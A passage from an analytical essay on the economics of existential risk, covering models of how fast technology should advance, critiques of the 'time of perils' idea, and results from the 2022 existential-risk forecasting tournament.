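The result holds only if an acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard rate, and by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor x, which falls as protective policies and tools improve. These improve with the calendar, however fast technology moves:

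A = (1 + t)^k, x = (1 + t)^(−2), H = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt.

The integral equals 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. With k = 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

The hazard rate falls towards zero in both cases, but that does not guarantee long-run survival. For the civilization with faster technological progress (k = 1.5), it falls in proportion to 1/√(1 + t), which is too slow to keep cumulative risk bounded. By t = 99, the slower civilization has accumulated a risk of 1.8 out of its eventual 2, while the faster one has accumulated 18, and its total keeps growing without limit.

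The two-stage example can have the same result. Suppose safety depends on a treaty and an inspection system, which remove the risk at either stage once they are in place. Governments need until year 150 to build them, regardless of what the laboratories do.

| Speed of technology | Survival if safety arrives with technology | Survival if safety arrives in year 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 86% |
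| Normal | 70% | 70% |
| Double | 84% | 58% |

At half speed, the treaty arrives before the second stage begins, so civilization never faces the higher hazard rate. At double speed, civilization spends a hundred years in the second stage instead of fifty. Both columns use the same hazard rates for the two stages, but slowing progress lowers the risk in one and raises it in the other.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

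The simple model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Anyone who thinks progress has raised the hazard rate so far could accelerate it only in the hope that the trend reverses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption in return for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The level of technology A is now also the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction they keep:

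consumption C = A × x,

hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant. They impose three conditions on the exponents:

- α is above 0, so technology raises the hazard rate if policy stays the same. This concedes the pessimist's view of history.
- β is greater than α, so a society that holds consumption constant and spends all further growth on safety can lower the hazard rate. Otherwise, avoiding catastrophe would require consumption to fall towards zero.
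- β is above 1, so each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.

The planner also needs a utility function to measure how much consumption is worth. The draft uses a standard one, u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), in which a higher γ makes extra consumption lose its value more quickly. When consumption is 1, life is no better than death. If γ is 2, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to utility, going from 2 to 4 adds 0.25, and going from 4 to 8 adds 0.125, so utility can't rise above 1 however much consumption grows.

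Early on, consumption is scarce and valuable, so the planner accepts every new risk and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people become richer, an extra percentage point of consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and from then on the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern some economists have proposed in which pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritize clean air. The result holds with a conventional discount rate of 2 percent a year and doesn't require the planner to have any special concern for posterity.

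Long-run survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. At the best policy, the planner is indifferent between raising consumption by 1 percent and lowering the hazard rate by a corresponding amount. The gain from consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the loss from risk is the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilization's future. When γ exceeds 1, the first shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard rate has to shrink too. It eventually falls at a constant percentage rate:

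(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × the growth rate of technology.

If γ is 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, so its total over time is infinite. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero. The draft cites macroeconomic estimates above 1, but economists estimated γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and financial risk, not from choices about extinction.

The draft illustrates the curve with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at nearly 0.2 percent about 25 years from now, and then declines by somewhat more than 0.4 percent of its value each year. The chance of long-run survival, counted from today, is about 65 percent. The 25 years before the peak contribute about 0.035 to cumulative risk.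 Because the decline is slow, the centuries after the peak contribute more than ten times as much.

In this simulation, the chance of survival is 65 percent, and a sudden jump in technology worth ten years of progress raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. Survival depends entirely on safety policy, because without it the hazard rate would rise forever and catastrophe would be certain.

Growth can also be too slow for policy to work. With the same parameters, if technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, it has to grow faster than t⁵. Otherwise, the hazard rate falls too slowly for anyone to survive in the long run. Expecting growth also makes a planner more careful immediately, because a richer future means there is more to lose.

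Growth lowers risk in the policy model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. In the long run, the fraction of potential consumption that people keep falls towards zero, though their consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their paper gives no support to people who want both fast progress and permanently light regulation.

### Risk from each new step

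Everything so far concerns state risk. Transition risk is the danger in each new step. In 2016 the economist Chad Jones modelled it as a game of Russian roulette, in which society chooses whether to keep pulling the trigger in return for higher consumption.

In the version of the game that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, every proportional increase in technology carries the same risk. Suppose that each doubling of technology adds 0.02 to cumulative risk. Ten doublings then add 0.2, which corresponds to an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, whether they take a century or a thousand years. Progressing twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same.

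A more general rule makes the yearly transition risk proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Crossing a given stretch of technology takes time proportional to 1/speed, so the total is proportional to

speed^ζ × 1/speed = speed^(ζ−1).

Jones's model is the case ζ = 1, where speed does not affect transition risk. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts transition risk by 29 percent, perhaps because one set of precautions covers several experiments. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles transition risk. This could happen if simultaneous experiments interact, or if researchers have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

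If all risk is transition risk, a civilization that stops advancing is safe from then on because it never attempts the remaining steps, but one that slows down still attempts all of them. In Jones's model, slowing down makes a civilization no safer, and if ζ is below 1, it leaves the civilization worse off.

Jones's planner chooses to stop at some finite level of technology if γ is greater than 1, because each further doubling brings the same danger and a smaller benefit. Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, he concluded that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. For example, if γ is 2 in the utility function above, someone who already consumes 8 has a utility of 0.875, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 1. That person should refuse infinite wealth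 if it comes with more than a 12.5 percent chance of death. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer life offsets the risk of death more directly than money does.

Policy also changes the effect of speed on transition risk. In the 2024 draft, once the planner has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that limit is 5, so an acceleration could reduce the total even if speed is quite dangerous in itself. This is because faster progress makes each year riskier, so the planner spends more on safety in that year.

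This last result depends on how far safety measures can be shared. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against ten risky experiments as well as against one, so running them all while it is in place is cheaper, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates how far safety measures can be shared, and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous. A limit of 5 is therefore better read as an upper range for favourable cases than as an estimate.

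### The safest speed

Real technologies bring both kinds of risk. If transition risk grows more than proportionally with speed, going slowly is dangerous because of state risk and going very fast is dangerous because of transition risk, so some speed in between is safest. Take a stretch of technology that lasts 100 years at normal speed, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and a transition risk proportional to the square of speed. If s is the speed relative to normal and c is the yearly transition risk at normal speed, then

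H = 100 × (0.001/s + c × s),

which is lowest when s = √(0.001/c). The table gives the chance of survival for two invented values of c.

| Speed | Transition risk of 0.025% a year at normal speed | Transition risk of 0.4% a year at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 67% | 61% |
| Half | 81% | **67%** |
| Normal | 88% | 61% |
| Double | **90%** | 43% |
| Quadruple | 88% | 20% |

The safest speed is twice the normal speed in the first case and half the normal speed in the second. A higher state risk would raise the safest speed. If there were no state risk, the safest speed would be zero.

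The December 2025 version focuses on this balance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that earlier economic models treat stagnation as perfectly safe, which it can't be if any risky technology already exists. They conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety, so there is no trade-off between them. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the new version, they add that a convex transition risk (ζ above 1) can make the safest rate finite.

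The new claim, that the safest rate of progress is positive, is weaker than the old one and easier to defend. The 2024 abstract held that acceleration usually increases risk only if policy fails badly or acceleration is dangerous in itself. A positive safest rate is much less useful for deciding what to do now, since the world may already be moving faster than that. 2PM overlooks this when it concludes that slowing progress usually raises the chance of civilization's failure. In the right-hand column of the table, the safest speed is also positive, but reaching it means slowing down by half. Recommending acceleration would require estimates of both kinds of risk at the current speed, which neither version of the paper claims to provide.

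### Competition between states

The planner in the model acts for the whole world and spends as much on safety as it is worth. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that this assumes away most of the problem. States fund war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or left behind, and they can have that fear at any level of wealth. A single rational planner would keep no nuclear weapons and would have been better prepared for COVID-19 after SARS.

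One could reply that impatience does more damage than rivalry. A large country might be willing to pay around ten times as much to prevent a global catastrophe if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, and thousands of times as much if it cared about future generations as much as the present one. But the model already includes impatience, and risk still peaks and then declines.

In the model, governments can also undervalue survival by a constant factor. If they count only a tenth of its true value, and the parameters of the 2024 simulation stay the same, they begin to sacrifice consumption roughly 80 years later, the hazard rate peaks at nearly five times its former height, and the chance of long-run survival drops from 65 percent to about 10 percent. Faster progress still reduces cumulative risk, because the hazard rate continues to depend only on the level of technology,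 so a civilization that moves faster spends less time near the higher peak.

This reply works better for neglect than for arms races. A government that neglects safety will spend more on it as the country grows richer, but one in an arms race may use the extra wealth to build more weapons, in which case the hazard rate might never fall. Greater concern for the future can make this worse by raising the value of winning. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war to avoid permanent totalitarian rule. If competitors take fewer precautions to stay ahead, faster progress also directly adds to transition risk.

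Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. They write that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe even by conventional standards. An unrestrained race between great powers might well be such a failure. But slowing down is hardest during a race, because a country that slows alone may lose the lead to its rival.

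### What drives the hazard rate

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument is outlined in a forum post called *Summary*, also questions the formula for the hazard rate. He considers Aschenbrenner's original model the best argument for a time of perils but thinks it attributes risk to the wrong source. In that model, risk comes from consumption, so a society becomes safer when it shifts workers from making consumer goods to producing safety. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks plausibly come from growing technology, since a society could consume less and still know how to engineer a pandemic.

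The 2024 draft only partly answers the criticism by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this is enough. Knowledge now raises the hazard rate, but giving up consumption still lowers it, and β > α guarantees that the reduction can eventually outweigh the increase. They impose this condition because without it civilization can't survive at an acceptable standard of living, so the speed of progress doesn't matter. That is a sensible reason to study the case, but it isn't evidence that the condition is true. For a weapon that anyone could build cheaply at home, extra spending might provide very little protection.

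Aschenbrenner was more guarded about this in the original paper. He warned in its abstract that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. The 2024 draft largely sets that possibility aside because neither speeding up nor slowing down can secure long-run survival in such a world. Civilization could still last for a longer or shorter time there, and the advice about speed changes. If γ is below 1, for instance, the draft finds that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy because it reaches a permanently higher hazard rate sooner.

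### Safety work that can't be sped up

As in the treaty example, speed can be harmful if protection takes a fixed number of years. Some real safety work seems to take a fixed amount of time. Diplomats have to build trust, regulators have to gain experience, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. More money or more automated researchers would help only a little. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Trammell is now studying how far research depends on experiments that people have to run one after another, and how the order in which technologies arrive affects catastrophic risk.

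A pause is worthwhile if the safety work done in the meantime removes more risk than the waiting adds. This condition is much easier to meet before a dangerous period than during one. In the two-stage example, a ten-year pause at the end of the first stage adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. The second stage carries a risk of 0.25, so the pause is worthwhile if ten years of preparation reduce that risk by more than 4 percent. A ten-year pause halfway through the second stage adds 0.05, with only 0.125 still to come, so preparation would have to remove more than 40 percent of the remaining risk.

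*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds this balance into a model of AI development, with separate shares for state risk and step risk. During a pause, safety research continues while progress in AI capabilities stops, and the added knowledge lowers later risk. The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40 percent after a pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the second figure for a different policy, so the benefit of pausing is an assumption of the model, not a result. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a pause helps only as long as the extra safety knowledge outweighs the risk of waiting.

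Defenders of speed can reply that waiting reduces risk only if people use the time to work on safety, and a poor or careless society might waste the extra years. Better technology also speeds up some kinds of protection. Faster gene sequencing, for example, shortens the search for a vaccine. This reply is fair for technical safety research, particularly where AI can do much of it, but less convincing for inspection regimes and international agreements, whose slowest steps involve people persuading one another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that prioritizing protective technology for even a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

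### A peak too high to cross

In comments on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about the argument for acceleration, one reader objects that the argument "probably breaks down if the peak is high enough", and another asks what would follow if most of the rise in risk still lay ahead. In the basic model, a higher peak makes speed more valuable, even though rushing towards a nearly fatal period sounds foolish. If the second stage of the example carried a hazard rate of 5 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent, the chance of survival would be 7 percent at normal speed and 27 percent at double speed.

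The comparison changes if civilization can remain at the first stage. Crossing the more dangerous second stage at normal speed adds 2.5 to cumulative risk, as much as 2,500 years at the first stage would add at 0.1 percent a year. Permanent stagnation would still end in catastrophe, but 2,500 years would give people a long time to look for a safer way through the second stage, and the basic model cannot represent that search.

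How long a delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how dangerous present technology is. Ord's table, which gives a cumulative risk of 0.197 for this century, offers a rough check. If halting progress eliminated the risks from AI and from other new or unforeseen technologies, but left engineered pandemics as dangerous as Ord thinks they are, the remaining hazards would add about 0.037 a century and take more than five centuries to reach 0.197. If the halt also removed the risk of engineered pandemics, the rest would take about sixty centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation instead uses a present hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, chosen to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, cumulative risk would reach 0.197 in only two centuries.

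The highest of these estimates for present technology gives some reason to favor faster progress, while the lowest gives little. The case for faster progress also depends on a safer period following the peak in risk. Without one, faster progress only brings civilization sooner to a state of permanent danger.

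## Whether risk will peak and then fall

The name for a dangerous period that gives way to lasting safety, the time of perils, comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that many civilizations suddenly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some limit what they do with it and survive while others perish. Thorstad examines the idea in *High risk, low reward*. Applied to humanity, it makes three claims:

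- existential risk is high now;
- it was much lower in the past;
- it will fall to a very low level fairly soon and stay there.

The third claim is the hardest to support, and the argument that extinction would be far worse than other catastrophes depends heavily on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Ord argues similarly. This argument is much weaker if humanity would soon die out anyway.

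### The value of a risky future

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Weighting each century's value by the chance of surviving it gives

expected value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

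If r is 20 percent, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. If r is 1 percent, it is worth 99v.

Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a tenth without affecting later centuries. If r is 20 percent, this makes survival 2 percentage points more likely. Surviving is worth 5v (v for this century and 4v for later ones), so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 1 percent, survival becomes only 0.1 percentage points more likely but is worth 100v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When r is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by more, but survival is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

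This result is awkward for people who believe both that risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad tries several ways to reconcile the two beliefs. The table shows the results of his formulas at both levels of risk.

| | r = 20% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Cut this century's risk by one percentage point | 0.05v | 1v |
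| Cut the risk in every century by a tenth | 0.56v | 11v |
| Cut this century's risk by a tenth, if each century's value grows in proportion to its number | 0.5v | 10v |
| The same, if value grows with the square of its number | 4.5v | 1,990v |

Each change makes risk reduction more valuable to someone who thinks risk is low than to someone who thinks it is high. Only a time of perils, a period of high risk followed by a permanent drop, reverses this. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20 percent a century during the perils.

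| Risk per century afterwards | 2 centuries of peril | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v |

The period of peril has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

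One reply is that people who doubt the time of perils but don't rule it out should still give it some weight. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the bottom left cell is right, and otherwise expects constant risk. The expected value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then about 1.7v, or 17 times its value under constant risk alone. If the chance is one in a million, the time of perils adds almost nothing to the expected value.

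The dispute is therefore partly about how improbable the hypothesis is before anyone looks for a mechanism. Sceptics can say that few quantities shoot up, drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Defenders can answer that the alternatives are strange too. Risk can't always have been 20 percent a century, because humanity would have died out long ago, and a recent jump followed by a permanent plateau is no more natural than a peak. This is a fair answer to someone who gives the hypothesis a one in a million chance. But it only supports the claim that risk will eventually fall by some amount, and a fall to 1 percent a century would not make risk reduction astronomically valuable.

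### Reasons to expect a fall

People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Something would have to cut risk by a factor of 200 to bring it from 20 percent a century to 0.1 percent.

Sagan thought greater wisdom would reduce the risk, because humanity had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a whole, acquiring virtues such as unity and patience even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. A unified world would count harm to everyone, but for a country with 5 percent of the world's population, the stakes would be only twenty times larger than if it counted harm to its own people alone. Some countries have made their institutions more patient, for example by appointing commissioners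 for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad's calculation underestimates how much unity would reduce risk. The factor of twenty measures how much more a government would care about a catastrophe, but unity would also end the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons however much they care about the danger. His objection that the argument lacks detail is harder to answer, since neither Sagan nor Ord explains how the world would become united or why this would happen soon.

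Wealth might also reduce risk, as in the Kuznets curve of risk, but Thorstad objects that safety research can create dangers of its own. Hiring more workers wouldn't stop a large asteroid today, so full protection would require new technology to deflect it. That technology could also steer an asteroid towards Earth, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Extra spending on safety therefore doesn't always reduce risk. But asteroids are an unusual case because the natural risk from them is already tiny, and many other protections, such as cleaner indoor air, have no obvious destructive use.

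Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of the risk in Ord's table. A hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could an engineered virus if people travelled between the planets. Ćirković argues that settlements many light years apart would have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere. Humanity won't have such settlements for many millennia, so they might keep risk low in the distant future but couldn't end the perils soon.

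Thorstad mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but he sets this argument aside as too complicated for the paper. The omission is significant because many people who think risk is high expect AI to be the turning point. Part of the danger from AI may also pass once the transition to advanced AI is over. Even if all of it did, the other risks in Ord's table would still total about 9 percent a century if nothing else changed. To end the time of perils, AI would also have to make pandemics, wars and later inventions much less dangerous.

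### Evidence from the past

The claim that risk used to be lower has the best support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit on the natural hazard rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based that limit on records of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have survived.

The length of humanity's past gives a similar limit. At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a lineage has a 10 percent chance of lasting 2 million years, roughly the age of the genus *Homo*. A much higher rate would make the survival of *Homo* very surprising. The same calculation for *Homo sapiens* alone, over about 200,000 years, gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. This evidence is subject to bias because only survivors can examine their own record. Evidence from other mammals largely avoids that bias because people can count the species that died out.

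The limit of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 0.01 percent a century, and Ord's estimate for this century is about 1,600 times as high. The limit is also close to the lowest risk in Thorstad's second table. To reach that risk, humanity would have to eliminate almost all the risk it has created and return to roughly the natural level.

The natural rate doesn't show how dangerous the present is, but nuclear close calls offer some evidence. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been ten such incidents. If each had a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be under 3 percent. At 10 percent each it would be 35 percent, and at 1 percent each it would be 90 percent. The absence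 of war is good evidence against the highest figure, but it does little to show which of the other two is right, even though one is ten times the other.

A close call can also reflect either luck or safeguards that work, and Petrov's judgment was arguably one of those safeguards. These incidents are also evidence about nuclear war, which most people might survive. Even if each incident had a 10 percent chance of starting a war, every war were full-scale, and Ord is right that such a war has a 2 percent chance of ending human potential, the existential risk would be about 2.5 percent a century. Close calls are a poor guide to whether risk has already peaked, too, because governments may still be keeping recent ones secret.

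### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most systematic evidence about future risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organizers next merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and finally showed each merged team another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their answers along the way.

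The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, and for persuasive explanations. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so for later dates they rewarded people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. This leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent dystopia.

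The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts' median forecasts by 2100 were 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, compared with 9 and 1 percent for superforecasters. The groups disagreed most about AI, which experts gave a 3 percent chance of causing extinction and superforecasters 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments.

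Forecasts for several dates imply a hazard rate for the years between them. For example, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.3 percent by 2050 and 1 percent by 2100. Those probabilities correspond to cumulative risks of 0.00300 and 0.01005, so the fifty years in between add 0.00705, or about 0.014 percent a year. The table shows the same calculation for other medians that Hadshar reports.

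| Implied hazard rate per year | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction from AI, experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction from natural causes, superforecasters | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

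The rate for natural causes stays almost constant at about 1 in 2 million a year, well below the limit of 1 in 870,000. All the other rates rise after 2030, but the evidence for a later fall is mixed. Superforecasters' rate for extinction from any cause levels off, while their rate for AI keeps rising. Experts' rate for AI falls by a little over a quarter. These are differences between group medians, so they may not match any individual's view. A fifty-year average could also hide a peak in the 2060s followed by a steep decline.

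A survey after the tournament asked 78 superforecasters and 23 experts to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform society as much, arrives by 2070. Experts' median probability of extinction was 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200, while superforecasters gave 1 and 3 percent. These medians imply that, if humanity survives to 2100, the risk over the next century is about 1.1 percent for experts and 2 percent for superforecasters. The experts' answers look like a time of perils in which most of the danger is over by 2100, but the superforecasters' don't, because their implied risk is higher in the century after 2100 than before it. Even the experts' 1.1 percent is near the top row of Thorstad's second table, well above the level at which risk reduction becomes astronomically valuable.

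There are reasons to treat all these numbers cautiously. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. The wording of a question can also affect estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

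### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

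Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, however. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The participants therefore had no general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

Forecasts made after the tournament also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, forecasting that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December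 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

These misses are strong evidence against risk estimates that depend on slow AI progress. The clearest example is the superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030, since they also gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If AGI arrives sooner than they expected, some of the risk should come sooner too.

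An estimate of AI risk combines how soon powerful AI will arrive with how likely it is to kill everyone once it does. Test scores are mainly evidence about the first, so faster progress on tests doesn't by itself mean that total risk is much higher. In the survey after the tournament, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the median superforecaster's extinction estimate for 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the median expert's from 2 to 6 percent. If both groups became certain that AGI was coming by then, their medians could still differ by a factor of six. Whether faster progress also changes cumulative risk depends on whether protection speeds up with it.

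The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. So although the experts forecast AI progress more accurately, this gives little reason so far to prefer their 6 percent estimate of risk to the lower estimate of 1 percent.

### Whether faster science is worth the danger

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) uses the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more harm than good. He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings forward a time of perils, starting around 2038, in which engineered pandemics are more likely.

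A simple version shows how the comparison works. A parent cares about a child and a grandchild, whose lives are each worth U. An extra year of science exposes both to the perils for a year longer, at an added risk of death d, which costs 2dU. The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild receives them. Higher income improves the grandchild's life by 0.125 percent and better health by 0.261 percent. The costs and benefits are equal when

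2dU = (0.00125 + 0.00261)U,

so the break-even value of d is about 0.2 percent a year.

In the full models, the break-even level is an added risk of death of 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year. From the tournament, Clancy derives an added risk of 0.0021 percent a year for superforecasters and 0.0385 percent for experts. Both are far below the break-even level, so the benefits of science far outweigh the deaths it may cause, as long as civilization survives.

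The possibility of extinction could make faster science harmful overall. Clancy infers an annual extinction risk during the time of perils of 0.00016 percent from the superforecasters' answers and 0.023 percent from the experts'. On the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good if the future beyond the present era is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's current wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years.

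Thorstad's formula gives rough values for the future. If risk stays at 20 percent a century, the future is worth 400 years like the present, which falls within the experts' range. At 1 percent, it is worth 9,900 years, and the added risk from faster science outweighs the benefits on the experts' figures but not on the superforecasters'. If risk drops to 0.01 percent a century after a short time of perils, the future is worth hundreds of thousands of years, and the added risk outweighs the benefits on both sets of figures. Believing that risk will fall can therefore be a reason to slow science down.

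That conclusion depends on what ends the perils. In Clancy's main model, they end only with a break from the present era, such as the arrival of transformative AI. The chance of a break is 2 percent a year however fast science moves, so starting the perils a year earlier adds a year of danger. If science itself brings safety, speeding it up could also end the perils sooner. Clancy finds some support for this in how quickly researchers respond to new threats. For example, about 5 percent of academic papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. Experts' forecasts also imply that the annual risk of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity falls from 0.41 percent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century, assuming no transformative AI or extinction from another cause. The superforecasters' figure falls only from 0.06 to 0.05 percent.

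Clancy calls the forecasts weak evidence for a time of perils because most of the changes over time are much smaller than the uncertainty in the medians, and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity. He leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, but the scores since then give no clear reason to prefer either group.

Rapid progress in AI also weakens the case for faster science in the main model. Clancy assumes that the benefits of research take 74 years to reach the average person, and counts them only if the present era lasts that long. If the era has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 22 percent chance of lasting 74 years. If AI raised the yearly chance to 5 percent, the chance of lasting 74 years would fall to about 2 percent, but the era would still have a 46 percent chance of lasting the 15 years until the perils begin.

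## Methods from engineering safety and insurance

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened at the plants they study, and insurers set premiums for disasters larger than any in their records. People who assess existential risk also have little data, and some have tried to borrow these methods. Most of the methods suit hazard-based assessment, because the analyst starts with a particular accident or system. A few can also help show how risk changes as technology advances.

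### Fault trees, event trees and shared causes

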